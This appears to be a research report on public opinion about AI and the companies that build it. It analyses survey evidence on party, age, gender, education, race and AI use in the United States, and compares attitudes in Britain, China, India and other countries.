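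Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into groups before looking at what they thought of AI. They took 243 items on values, trust and social position, none of them about AI, and compressed them into ten dimensions using software that keeps similar people close together. They then merged neighbouring respondents step by step until eleven groups remained. Leaving AI out of the grouping matters because groups formed partly from AI questions are bound to differ on AI. Flanders and Nungsari make this criticism of Shum and Lau, whose study of older adults in Hong Kong found enthusiasts, sceptics and the undecided.

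The groups did not split into camps for and against AI, and each contained large numbers of people on both sides. The most favourable group, secular people with liberal views on private life and little confidence in institutions, was 62.2% favourable. The least favourable, religious people with restrictive views on family morality, was 49.1% favourable. But three other religious groups were above 60%, and the most cosmopolitan and secular group was only 54.1% favourable.

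Flanders and Nungsari find that differences between the groups account for 0.70% of the variation in people's answers.

- When 57.4% of people give one answer and 42.6% the other, the variance of the answers is 0.574 × 0.426, or about 0.245.
- Each group adds its share of the sample multiplied by the square of its distance from the average. The least favourable group is 8.8% of the sample and 8.3 points below average, so it adds 0.088 × 0.083², or 0.0006.
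- The eleven groups together add about 0.0017, which is 0.7% of 0.245.

The remaining 99.3% of the variation lies between people in the same group. Values matter more than that figure suggests, though, because this measure makes almost any difference between groups look tiny. If the parties were equal in size, the 12-point party gap that Pew Research Center (2026) found in confidence in companies would account for only 1.5% of the variation. That is still twice the share that eleven detailed value profiles account for across 24 countries. The two questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that party loyalty divides Americans over AI companies more than deeper values divide people over AI.

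The question that best predicted opinion of AI was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. In each of the 24 countries, it was among the ten strongest predictors in at least one run of Flanders and Nungsari's model. In the group of ten countries that includes the United States, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots were about 14 points more likely to call AI good for humanity. This is evidence that hostility to AI is not wholly separate from attitudes to technology in general. But the question explains only part of the difference in opinion. Given one favourable and one unfavourable respondent chosen at random, the full model identified the favourable one 77% of the time, compared with 75% when the science question was left out.

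Confidence in social media was associated with a favourable view of AI, while confidence in government and political leaders was sometimes associated with an unfavourable one after controlling for the other variables in the model. People who trust institutions in general are therefore not reliably friendlier to AI, although they would be if hostility to AI were part of a general distrust of institutions.

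Changing the study's settings moved many people into different groups, although two alternative versions still left about 99% of the variation inside the groups. The survey did not ask about AI companies. The pooled result is weak evidence about any one country, and party competition is unusually fierce in the United States. Flanders and Nungsari cite research by Elder and O'Brian suggesting that opinions are more likely to align when leaders and parties keep linking them, so Americans could still divide into camps of their own.

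### Corporations, ideology and populism

Psychologists have found a more specific link between distrust of companies and attitudes to AI. Schepman and Rodway built a questionnaire, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, that scores positive and negative attitudes separately, because one person can hold both. According to Flanders and Nungsari's summary, Schepman and Rodway found in 2023 that people with more general trust had more positive attitudes to AI, and people who distrusted corporations had more negative ones. Many of CBS's respondents held both attitudes, looking forward to better medicine while expecting the companies to abuse their position.

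This finding favours inheritance over general distrust, because negative attitudes to AI are associated with suspicion of corporations in particular. But it doesn't show which corporations people suspect. They may resent banks and oil companies and extend the same suspicion to AI, in which case the public's hostility to Facebook is only one part of a wider hostility to big business.

In a nationally representative survey of American adults reported in *In AI We Trust* (2025), those with more trust in the people and organisations that manage AI supported AI more. This was partly because they saw larger benefits and smaller risks, and partly for reasons the survey did not capture. The strength or direction of the link between trust and support differed between liberals and conservatives, as did the link between the news people followed and their trust. This suggests that hostility to AI is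 not only a by-product of low trust, because if it were, the same amount of distrust should have the same effect on everyone.

People may also judge AI by the institution that uses it because they cannot judge the software. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI systems. A patient who trusts a hospital, for example, may accept its diagnostic program without knowing anything about it. They also found that people accept AI more readily in medicine than in policing or surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with general hostility to the technology or its makers.

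Molina and Sundar found that people who distrust other humans are sometimes more willing to let software moderate online content. A Republican who was convinced that Facebook's moderators were biased might, for the same reason, have welcomed software instead.

Evidence on populism, the belief that a corrupt elite rules at ordinary people's expense, is thinner. An article in Tech Policy Press divides Californians into groups that include "alarmed populists". Another group, the "pragmatic skeptics", made up 14% and had some of the most ideological views of power, with clear heroes and villains. They worried about jobs, inequality and privacy but were open to persuasion. A third group was strongly Democratic and optimistic about innovation if the rules were enforceable. The researchers sorted people partly by their views of AI, so the study is open to the same objection as the one from Hong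 Kong. It describes how populism and fear of AI combine in some people but doesn't show that populists fear AI more than others do.

No study appears to have measured the correlation between hostility to AI and affective polarisation. The nearest substitute is Morning Consult's finding that trust in AI brands differs more by opinion of Trump than by party, but feelings about Trump are not the same as feelings about his voters. A direct test would ask the same people to rate both parties on a feeling thermometer and to say how much they trust AI companies. If affective polarisation matters, then among Democrats with the same views on regulation and jobs, those who feel coldest towards Republicans should distrust the companies most.

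### Why one survey cannot show which attitude came first

Most of this research relies on surveying each person once. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and only 12% were survey experiments. A cross-sectional survey, which is taken at a single point in time, can show that two attitudes are correlated but not which one caused the other.

In a hypothetical 2026 survey of 100 people, 40 distrust both corporations and AI, 40 trust both, 10 distrust only corporations and 10 distrust only AI. At least three histories could produce these results. Fifty people may have distrusted corporations since the 2008 financial crisis, and 40 of them turned against AI when it arrived. Or 50 people may have turned against AI after a round of layoffs in 2025, and 40 of them came to distrust corporations as a result. Or something else, such as losing a job or disliking Trump,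 may have caused both kinds of distrust.

Surveying the same 100 people in 2020 and again in 2026 would help decide between the two histories. Under the first, fifty of them would already distrust corporations in 2020, while under the second, few would. The Annenberg panel surveyed the same people again after only four months, which is too short a gap to trace an opinion that may be ten years old.

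Polls that survey different people each time can partly separate cause from effect, because they show which change came first. Approval of technology companies fell 21 points in Pew's surveys between 2015 and 2019, and confidence in them fell from 32% to 26% in Gallup's between 2020 and June 2022. Both falls came before ChatGPT, so fear of chatbots cannot have caused them. Confidence in Gallup's surveys then held at 26% or 27% until 2024 and dropped to 20% by 2026, when AI dominated news about the industry. By then AI may have been damaging the companies' reputation as much as their reputation was damaging trust in AI. No poll shows whether the people who lost faith in Facebook in 2018 are the ones who fear AI today.

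### Old companies and new ones

In *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, Stewart and Tanner (2026) argue that distrust of AI carries over from earlier technology. The companies building AI, they write, are mostly the same ones that gathered power over the past two decades, so people who saw what social media did are right to be wary of what those companies promise next. They argue that people react similarly to newer firms such as OpenAI, citing complaints in late 2025 from ChatGPT users who mistook app suggestions for advertisements. The example is weak evidence because one episode of annoyance with a product cannot show what caused the annoyance. Stewart and Tanner work at the Brookings Institution, which takes unrestricted donations from Microsoft, though their argument does not favor Microsoft.

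Opinion of technology companies explains some of the party differences over AI well. In the early 2020s Republicans were angrier than Democrats at technology companies and more worried about AI, and by the middle of 2026 both differences had reversed. The explanation fits the summer of 2024 badly. Republicans were then 12 points less confident than Democrats in large technology companies, yet Pew found the parties level on whether companies would use AI responsibly. This may be because Pew asked broadly about "U.S. companies", and Republicans had slightly more confidence than Democrats in big business. Since then, Republican confidence has risen relative to Democratic confidence by 28 points on technology companies, 20 on big business and 13 on companies' use of AI. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it and Gallup doesn't, which would shrink Pew's figure somewhat.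 Even so, opinion of AI companies has not simply followed opinion of the technology industry.

Much of the anger is also directed at "Big Tech" as a category rather than at particular firms. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, cites November 2025 polling by David Shor, a Democratic pollster, in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2. Most of the firms that make up "Big Tech" are popular, so if AI inherited a bad reputation, it came from the label rather than the companies.

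The Harris scores for OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that hostility to AI comes from older anger at technology or a general distrust of institutions. Both companies are young and best known for chatbots, and neither has run a social network that could ban a politician, so either cause should have hurt them about equally. Yet Anthropic ranked far higher and had almost no party gap, though probably in part because few people know it well enough to rate it. Nvidia had a widening party gap even though it sells chips and took no part in the quarrel over content moderation. That gap could come from its chief executive's appearances with Trump or its dependence on the growth of AI, rather than from grievances of the 2010s.

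## Differences by age, gender, education, race and use of AI

On several questions about AI, the gap between the parties is smaller than the gap between other groups of Americans. A Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 allows the fairest comparison, because Quinnipiac asked the same adults every question and published the answers by party, sex, education, income and generation. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the group named first in the column heading gave the critical answer more often. Gen Z means adults born from 1997 to 2008, and baby boomers are people born from 1946 to 1964.

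| Critical answer | Democrats vs Republicans | Women vs men | No degree vs degree | Income under $50,000 vs over $200,000 | Gen Z vs baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 21 | 12 | −1 | 9 | −4 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 7 | 12 | 7 | 19 | −3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 10 | 17 | 8 | 25 | 7 |
| Can hardly ever trust AI's information | −1 | 0 | 13 | 19 | −8 |
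| AI will reduce job opportunities | 17 | 9 | −5 | 9 | 15 |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 17 | 1 | −7 | 2 | 1 |
| AI's leaders do not represent my interests | 19 | −4 | −11 | −3 | 9 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 29 | 3 | −9 | −1 | 4 |

If each group makes up about the same share of the sample as of the population, chance alone could produce gaps of up to about 7 points between the sexes or education levels, 9 between parties, 10 between generations and 12 between income groups.

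The party gap is far larger than any other in the last three rows, which concern the people and institutions in charge of AI. Income and sex both divide people more than party does on harm in daily life and in health care. The parties do not differ at all on whether AI's answers are reliable. Quinnipiac counts people who lean toward a party as independents, which probably makes its party gaps somewhat wider than Pew's would be.

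In the April 2026 Fox News poll, voters in households earning $100,000 or more were about as likely as Republicans to have a favourable view of AI (54% and 53%). Among all voters, 43% had a favourable view. Women without a college degree were about as likely as Democrats to have an unfavourable view (60% and 61%).

### Age

Young adults use AI more than any other age group, and their opinion of it has fallen fastest. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. McClain and Park report these percentages, by age, of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

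| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Every age group became much more concerned between 2022 and 2023. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among under-30s and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The national figure has barely moved because these changes offset each other, as the changes in the two parties did. Under-30s were the least concerned group until 2025. They are now as concerned as every other group except people aged 50 to 64, who are less concerned. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

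The June 2026 sample probably included about 490 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points on a change from the year before. The 8-point rise since 2025 only just exceeds that margin, while the 16-point rise since 2024 is well beyond it.

Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, according to Gallup. The share who did not trust them at all rose from 29% to 41%. If about 500 young adults took part each year, the margin of error on the 10-point fall is about 8 points, so the true fall could be quite small. But a real change is likely, because outright distrust rose and answers to other questions moved similarly. In the same survey, 47% of young adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024.

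Young adults account for a large part of the national decline in trust in Gallup's data. If they are a fifth of the population, their 10-point fall accounts for 2 points of the 4-point national fall. Trust among people over 30 must then have dropped by only 2 or 3 points. In 2025 young adults trusted businesses about as much as older adults did, but by 2026 they were about 9 points behind.

Worry about jobs is the most obvious reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of under-30s expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup found a similar rise, from 62% to 75%, in a single year. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites a poll in which 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Actual losses appear to be much rarer. Unemployment among graduates under 29 has risen from 3.1% before the pandemic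 to 3.7% since 2022, and Axios notes that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may explain some of the slower hiring.

However, young adults are not especially worried about the jobs they already have. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's winter survey, 29% of adults under 30 were worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. A young person who works part-time in a café may not think AI threatens that job but may still doubt that they will find an office job later.

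Young adults' concerns go beyond jobs. Annenberg's widest age gap is over the environment, which 67% of under-30s and 35% of people aged 65 and over expect AI to harm. That 32-point gap is wider than the 21-point party gap on the same question. Young adults are also almost evenly split over whether chatbots help their own creativity (25%) or hurt it (20%), while in older groups more people say chatbots help than hurt.

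Part of the age gap exists because older people are less likely to have a view. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society over 20 years, 48% of under-30s and 35% of people over 65 expected it to be negative, but 8% of the younger group and 21% of the older group were unsure. Among those with a view, the shares are 52% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. Excluding unsure respondents also cuts the gap on AI's effect on them personally from 9 points to about 3. CNBC's poll may overstate young adults' distrust of AI executives because it didn't let them say they were unsure.

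### Gender

Women expect more harm from AI than men do, but they are no more suspicious of the people who run it. In Pew's February survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive one. Women were also 10 points more likely to say that AI is advancing too quickly. In Quinnipiac's poll, men and women were 17 points apart on health care but only 1 point apart on whether businesses are open enough about AI.

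The gap between women and men may have widened recently. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) compares two surveys from 2025 that asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over 20 years. In August, 51% of women and 52% of men said worse. In November, 59% of women and 49% of men did. Each survey covered only about 1,100 people, so the change could be partly due to chance, though Pew also found a gap about as large as November's in its larger survey.

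Among employed people in Quinnipiac's poll, 39% of women and 23% of men were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, while Democrats and Republicans were almost equally concerned. Women's greater concern may be reasonable, because they hold most clerical and administrative jobs, which are among the easiest for chatbots to do. The poll included perhaps 350 employed women, a small sample, but the 16-point gap is larger than the margin of error.

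### Race, education and income

In Pew's data, 70% of Asian Americans use chatbots, compared with 49% of Black and Hispanic adults and 46% of white adults.

| Expected effect of AI on society over 20 years, % | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 15 | 18 | 15 | 30 |
| Equally positive and negative | 30 | 29 | 32 | 38 |
| Negative | 43 | 36 | 35 | 24 |
| Not sure | 12 | 18 | 18 | 8 |

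Asian adults are also the only group in which more people expect AI to be good for them personally (41%) than bad (20%). Pew interviewed 554 of them, all in English, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. The difference remains when Pew controls for gender, age, income and education. Pew does not control for party, but party is unlikely to explain the difference, because white adults are the most pessimistic of the four groups and the most Republican, yet Republicans as a whole are slightly less pessimistic than Democrats.

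People with more education tend to trust information from AI more but AI's leaders less. NORC found that 61% of people with a bachelor's degree had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 41% of people with a high-school education or less. But graduates were 11 points more likely than other people to tell Quinnipiac that AI's leaders did not represent their interests. Half of employed graduates used AI at work, compared with 22% of employees without a degree, so they had more chance to learn that the tools can be useful. They were probably also more likely to know who makes the tools, since only 40% of graduates said they didn't know enough to judge the leaders, compared with 49% of other people.

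Self-described knowledge follows the same pattern. Among people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very concerned (50% to 31%) and to trust AI's information at least most of the time (25% to 12%). People who said they knew more therefore tended to have more confidence in the product but less in its makers, which only partly supports the argument AI companies sometimes make that the public will come round once people understand the technology.

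Richer people are more hopeful about AI than poorer people. Pew found that 34% of upper-income adults expected AI to benefit them personally and 24% expected it to harm them. Among lower-income adults, 17% expected benefit and 32% expected harm. As with age, many people in the less hopeful group were undecided: 27% of lower-income adults were not sure, compared with 11% of upper-income adults.

### Use of AI

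Trust differs more by AI use than by age, gender, education or race. In NORC's November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives trusted its information at least to some extent, as did 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but the results would look the same if people who already trusted AI were more likely to use it.

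Users of AI can be more likely than non-users to trust it even if using it changes nobody's opinion. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people trust AI and 50 do not. Forty of those who trust it start using it, as do ten of those who don't, perhaps because an employer expects it. A poll would then find that 80% of users and 20% of non-users trust AI, the same shares that NORC found at the two ends of its scale.

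Now suppose that a year later another 5 trusting people and 15 doubters have started using AI. Of the 70 users, 45 trust AI, or 64%. Of the 30 non-users, 5 trust it, or 17%. Trust has dropped in both groups, though nobody has changed their mind. As a technology spreads beyond enthusiasts, the average user becomes less enthusiastic, so users can appear to grow disappointed over time even if no individual does.

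Statistical controls cannot fully separate these explanations. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) sets out a model, using Pew data, that estimates the association between AI use and attitudes to AI while holding age, sex, race, education, income, region and political ideology constant. A single survey cannot show whether the use or the attitude came first. People of the same age, income and politics can also differ in curiosity, which may lead some of them both to use AI and to think well of it.

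Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was associated with whether they had used a program such as ChatGPT, whether they trusted science, and whether they preferred caution to unrestricted innovation. Trust in science and a preference for caution seem more likely to affect whether people use AI than to result from using it. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025) concludes that attitudes to AI and experience of it shape opinion more than demographic traits do. This finding is weaker than it seems, because an attitude to AI is bound to predict other opinions about AI better than age or sex does.

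Trends give some reason to doubt that using AI makes people much more favourable towards it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Trust in information from AI did not change, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. That gap had closed by February 2026, but women were still more negative about AI. Even so, use could have improved opinions while bad news lowered them by more.

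Little research on AI follows the same people over time. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a study that surveyed students about GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, before they used it, soon afterwards, and after extended use. At the start, their average answers to six statements expressing trust were below the neutral point. After extended use, they agreed more that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. The study had no comparison group of students who did not use Copilot, so some of the change might have come from the students' growing skill as programmers. It also measured trust in Copilot, which can rise without any rise in trust in its owner, Microsoft.

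Annenberg's panel could show whether people who started using AI more also became more favourable to it, but Annenberg publishes changes in individuals' views only for the panel as a whole. It does compare users with non-users. In the summer wave, 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. Heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose new data centres in their area (60% against 64%), and the groups did not differ on privacy.

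Use cannot explain the party gap in any case. Pew found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots.

### Whether the party gap is an age gap

Young adults are more likely than older ones to be Democrats, so some of the gap between the parties might be due to age. Suppose that 40 of 100 Democrats and 20 of 100 Republicans are under 30, and that in both parties 70% of people under 30 and 50% of everyone else distrust AI companies. Then 58% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans would distrust AI companies, even though party itself makes no difference.

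| | Under 30 who distrust | 30 and over who distrust | Total who distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Democrats | 28 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 58 |
| 100 Republicans | 14 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 54 |

A pollster would report a 4-point party gap that comes entirely from the parties' different age makeup. The gap equals the 20-point difference in the share of young people multiplied by the 20-point difference in distrust between young and old.

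The same multiplication gives a rough answer for the real parties. Assuming that 22% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans are under 30, the difference is 7 points. Gallup's results imply that young adults were about 9 points less trusting of businesses than everyone else in 2026. Age would then account for about 0.6 of a point (7% of 9) of the 12-point party gap that Pew found in confidence in companies. Even if the parties differed in age as much as in the invented example, age would account for less than 2 points. These estimates probably overstate the effect of age, because some young adults may distrust businesses as a result of being Democrats.

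Age doesn't explain the change over time any better. The 10-point fall in young adults' trust would by itself have lowered average trust by 2.2 points among Democrats and 1.5 among Republicans. That is a difference of less than a point, but the swing between the parties in Pew's data was 13 points. Most of the Democrats who lost confidence must therefore have been over 30.

Education, like age, contributes to the party gap but is too weak to explain it. If 42% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans have a degree, the 11-point gap between graduates and other people on whether AI's leaders represent them would account for about 1.3 points of the 19-point party gap.

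The party gap, by contrast, would probably be larger if both parties had the same racial make-up. White adults are about 8 points more likely than everyone else to expect AI to harm society. If 80% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats are white, racial make-up alone would make Republicans 2 points more pessimistic than Democrats. Pew found Democrats 6 points more pessimistic, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans of the same race may be nearer 8 points.

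These estimates come from published totals and assume that age, education and race affect both parties equally. They would miss a party gap that is large among older people and absent among the young. No published analysis appears to report the party gap in trust in AI companies with age held constant. The model in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* includes age and ideology, but it is designed to estimate the association with use, has no measure of party, and leaves out the survey's weights. Pew could settle this with one table of confidence in companies by age within each party. Its February sample included 723 people under 30, enough to detect a 12-point gap between young Democrats and young Republicans, though not a much smaller one.

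## How political divides over AI differ in other countries

If cues from national party leaders cause the American party gap, other countries should have different gaps, or none, because their leaders have taken different positions. If the gap comes from something right-wing voters everywhere share, such as a dislike of regulation, it should be similar across countries. Foreign surveys test this only indirectly, because they cover regulation and governments far more often than AI companies. They show almost no general left–right divide over whether to regulate AI, but a wide one over whether to trust the United States to regulate it.

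### Left and right in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, all above the midpoint.

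Left–right position made almost no difference. With age, education, income and several attitudes held constant, people on the left scored 0.09 points above the centre and people on the right 0.04 points below it, and neither difference was statistically significant. People who saw AI mainly as a risk, however, scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

Trust in technology firms did not predict opposition to regulation either. People who trusted the firms scored 0.13 points higher on support for regulation than people who did not, a difference within its margin of error of 0.16. If trusting people wanted to leave the companies alone, they would be expected to score lower.

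The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, like the one on jobs and prices. Each person compared nine pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which aimed at people's safety or at innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being picked by about 12 percentage points, four times the effect of either of the other two features. People on the left and right made similar choices. Trust in technology firms did matter here, since people who trusted them preferred government rules less strongly, though even they leaned slightly towards the government.

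Social position divided people more than ideology did. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over company authority was 8.6 points stronger.

These results do not rule out party divides within a country. The estimates for left and right pool all seven countries, so if the left wanted more regulation in Germany and the right wanted more in India, the differences could cancel out. The study also measures ideology with three questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so a British voter who wants public ownership of the railways could count as left-wing while supporting Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The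 study is good evidence against a uniform left–right divide, but it cannot show whether voters follow their own party's leaders.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries measured trust in regulators, which divides people politically. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April, along with Pew's surveys of Americans that March and June. The table gives percentages for seven of the countries. The trust columns show the share with "a lot" or "some" trust in each regulator to regulate AI effectively.

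| Country | More concerned than excited | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Australia | 49 | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Greece | 47 | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Germany | 29 | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| India | 19 | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| South Korea | 16 | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
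| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Americans and Italians tied as the most concerned publics in the survey, and American Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned at the time, so a public can be worried about AI without a party divide. Poushter and colleagues break concern down by age, gender, education and internet use, but not by party. The age gap is much wider in some countries than in the United States. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35, a gap of 41 points compared with 7 points among Americans.

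In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. The American split over trust in the government, in which Republicans became more trusting when Trump replaced Biden, therefore looks like an ordinary effect of which party is in power.

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that in 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did. The table shows some of the gaps.

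| Country | Left, trust the US (%) | Right, trust the US (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15 | 53 | 38 |
| United States | 31 | 56 | 25 |
| Spain | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 46 | 17 |
| Germany | 24 | 41 | 17 |
| France | 16 | 27 | 11 |
| Turkey | 30 | 16 | −14 |

The Australian gap is wider than the American one, even though few Australians can know much about American AI policy. Their answers more likely reflected their views of America or of Trump. In every country surveyed outside the United States, people's general opinion of the US also predicted their answers. In Turkey, where the right was more distrustful, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

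Trump probably accounts for some of this, because he took office less than two weeks after the interviews began. But Pew has no matching survey from Biden's presidency, so it is impossible to tell whether the Australian right became more favorable to American regulation when Trump returned, as Republicans did, or has always viewed Washington more favorably.

Germany has the widest party divide over whether to trust the EU to regulate AI. Among people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, 43% trusted the EU to do this, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. The gap was 21 points for the Sweden Democrats, 17 for Reform UK and 14 for France's National Rally. Supporters of the AfD, Reform UK and National Rally were also more likely than other people to trust the United States.

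The EU passed a strict AI law in 2024, while the Trump administration opposes regulation, so a German who trusts the US government and distrusts the EU is closer to the position most AI companies would prefer. This does not show that AfD supporters trust the companies, because they dislike the EU for reasons unrelated to AI, and Pew did not ask about OpenAI or Google. Europeans may also distrust American companies because they are American, whatever their view of AI.

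### Britain

The evidence about companies is better in Britain, and it shows that a public can distrust them without an American-style party dispute. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the largest AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 18% of 1,427 adults on a probability panel were confident that AI was being used responsibly and 47% were not.

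King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66% of Britons surveyed wanted close regulation of AI firms, even if it slowed development and innovation. The polling firm Opinium conducted the interviews in the second half of April 2026, according to King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026).

The most detailed evidence on party differences comes from *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025. It found that 69% were more concerned than excited about AI's future and 19% were more excited than concerned. Pew's figures for Britain earlier that year were 39% and 13%, but Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 46% did. If opinion barely changed between the two surveys, most people who choose the middle answer lean towards concern when they have to pick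 a side.

In the UK, people who voted for the governing centre-left Labour Party in 2024 but had since left it were much more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. They saw more risks, felt less protected and were more likely to say the technology was moving too fast. Former Labour voters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the left-wing Greens, while those who did not tended to move to the right-wing Reform UK.

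In Britain, the divide over AI runs between the governing Labour party and its challengers on both left and right. Voters who have stayed with Labour are less worried about AI than those who have left. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports that Labour supporters are also the heaviest users of AI assistants, and that frequent users in its poll were more optimistic than other people. Politicians mostly divide the same way, and the main enthusiasts are on the centre-left. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, have both urged the country to embrace AI, while the Green politician Zack Polanski has questioned Blair's ties to technology donors.

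Reform voters are less friendly to the AI industry than their party's ties to Trump would suggest. The party's leader, Nigel Farage, is a long-standing ally of Trump, but the people who left Labour for Reform were more worried about AI than those who stayed, and a majority of Reform voters preferred an argument for reining in technology billionaires to a pro-business alternative. They resemble the American Republicans who support Trump and still want more rules.

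Former Labour voters are only some of Reform's supporters, and the rest may be less worried about AI. People who abandon a governing party are also likely to be unhappy about many things, such as their income or public services, and may extend that unhappiness to AI. People answered Stone's survey only once, so it cannot show whether worry about AI pushed anyone out of Labour.

In the survey, only 10% of Britons agreed that "we should trust companies to innovate responsibly", while 85% said strong laws were needed. But the first statement also said that government should not stand in the way with more rules, so it is hard to tell from the 10% figure how many Britons would leave AI safety to companies. Someone who trusts Google and also wants a law would have had to choose the second statement, as many people in Lundgren and Tallberg's study probably would have.

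### Why answers from China and India are hard to compare

People in India and China appear to be among the most trusting in the world, but the surveys measure their trust in the state better than their trust in AI companies. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share in the survey. It did not interview people in China. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in "technology companies", which covers far more than AI.

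The nearest comparison is Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which people in both countries chose between rules from governments and rules from technology firms. Of the seven publics, the Chinese most strongly preferred government rules. Indians had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules from the firms. Publics with high trust in their government can evidently have very different views of companies.

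People can also trust a regulator without having an opinion of AI. In Pew's survey, 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI and 32% a little, but 89% trusted India to regulate it. At least 43% of Indian adults therefore expressed trust without saying they had heard anything about AI. Their answers probably reflect confidence in the country or its government.

The political setting affects what people are willing to tell a pollster. Lundgren and Tallberg classify China as a closed autocracy, where people who doubt the state's rules have good reason to keep quiet. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attribute to a habit of using the upper end of scales. Asking people to choose between two proposals avoids this problem, because they can pick only one. Fear can still affect their answers, though, because choosing a company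 over the government may feel risky.

People in different countries also have different companies in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, where the main suppliers are domestic firms under close state supervision, while Indians are more likely to think of an American company. If people in both countries say they trust "technology companies", the Chinese respondents may be expressing trust in their government's regulator and the Indian respondents trust in a Californian brand. Biały and colleagues found that studies use "trust" to mean anything from a system's reliability to confidence in its developers, which makes the results even harder to compare.

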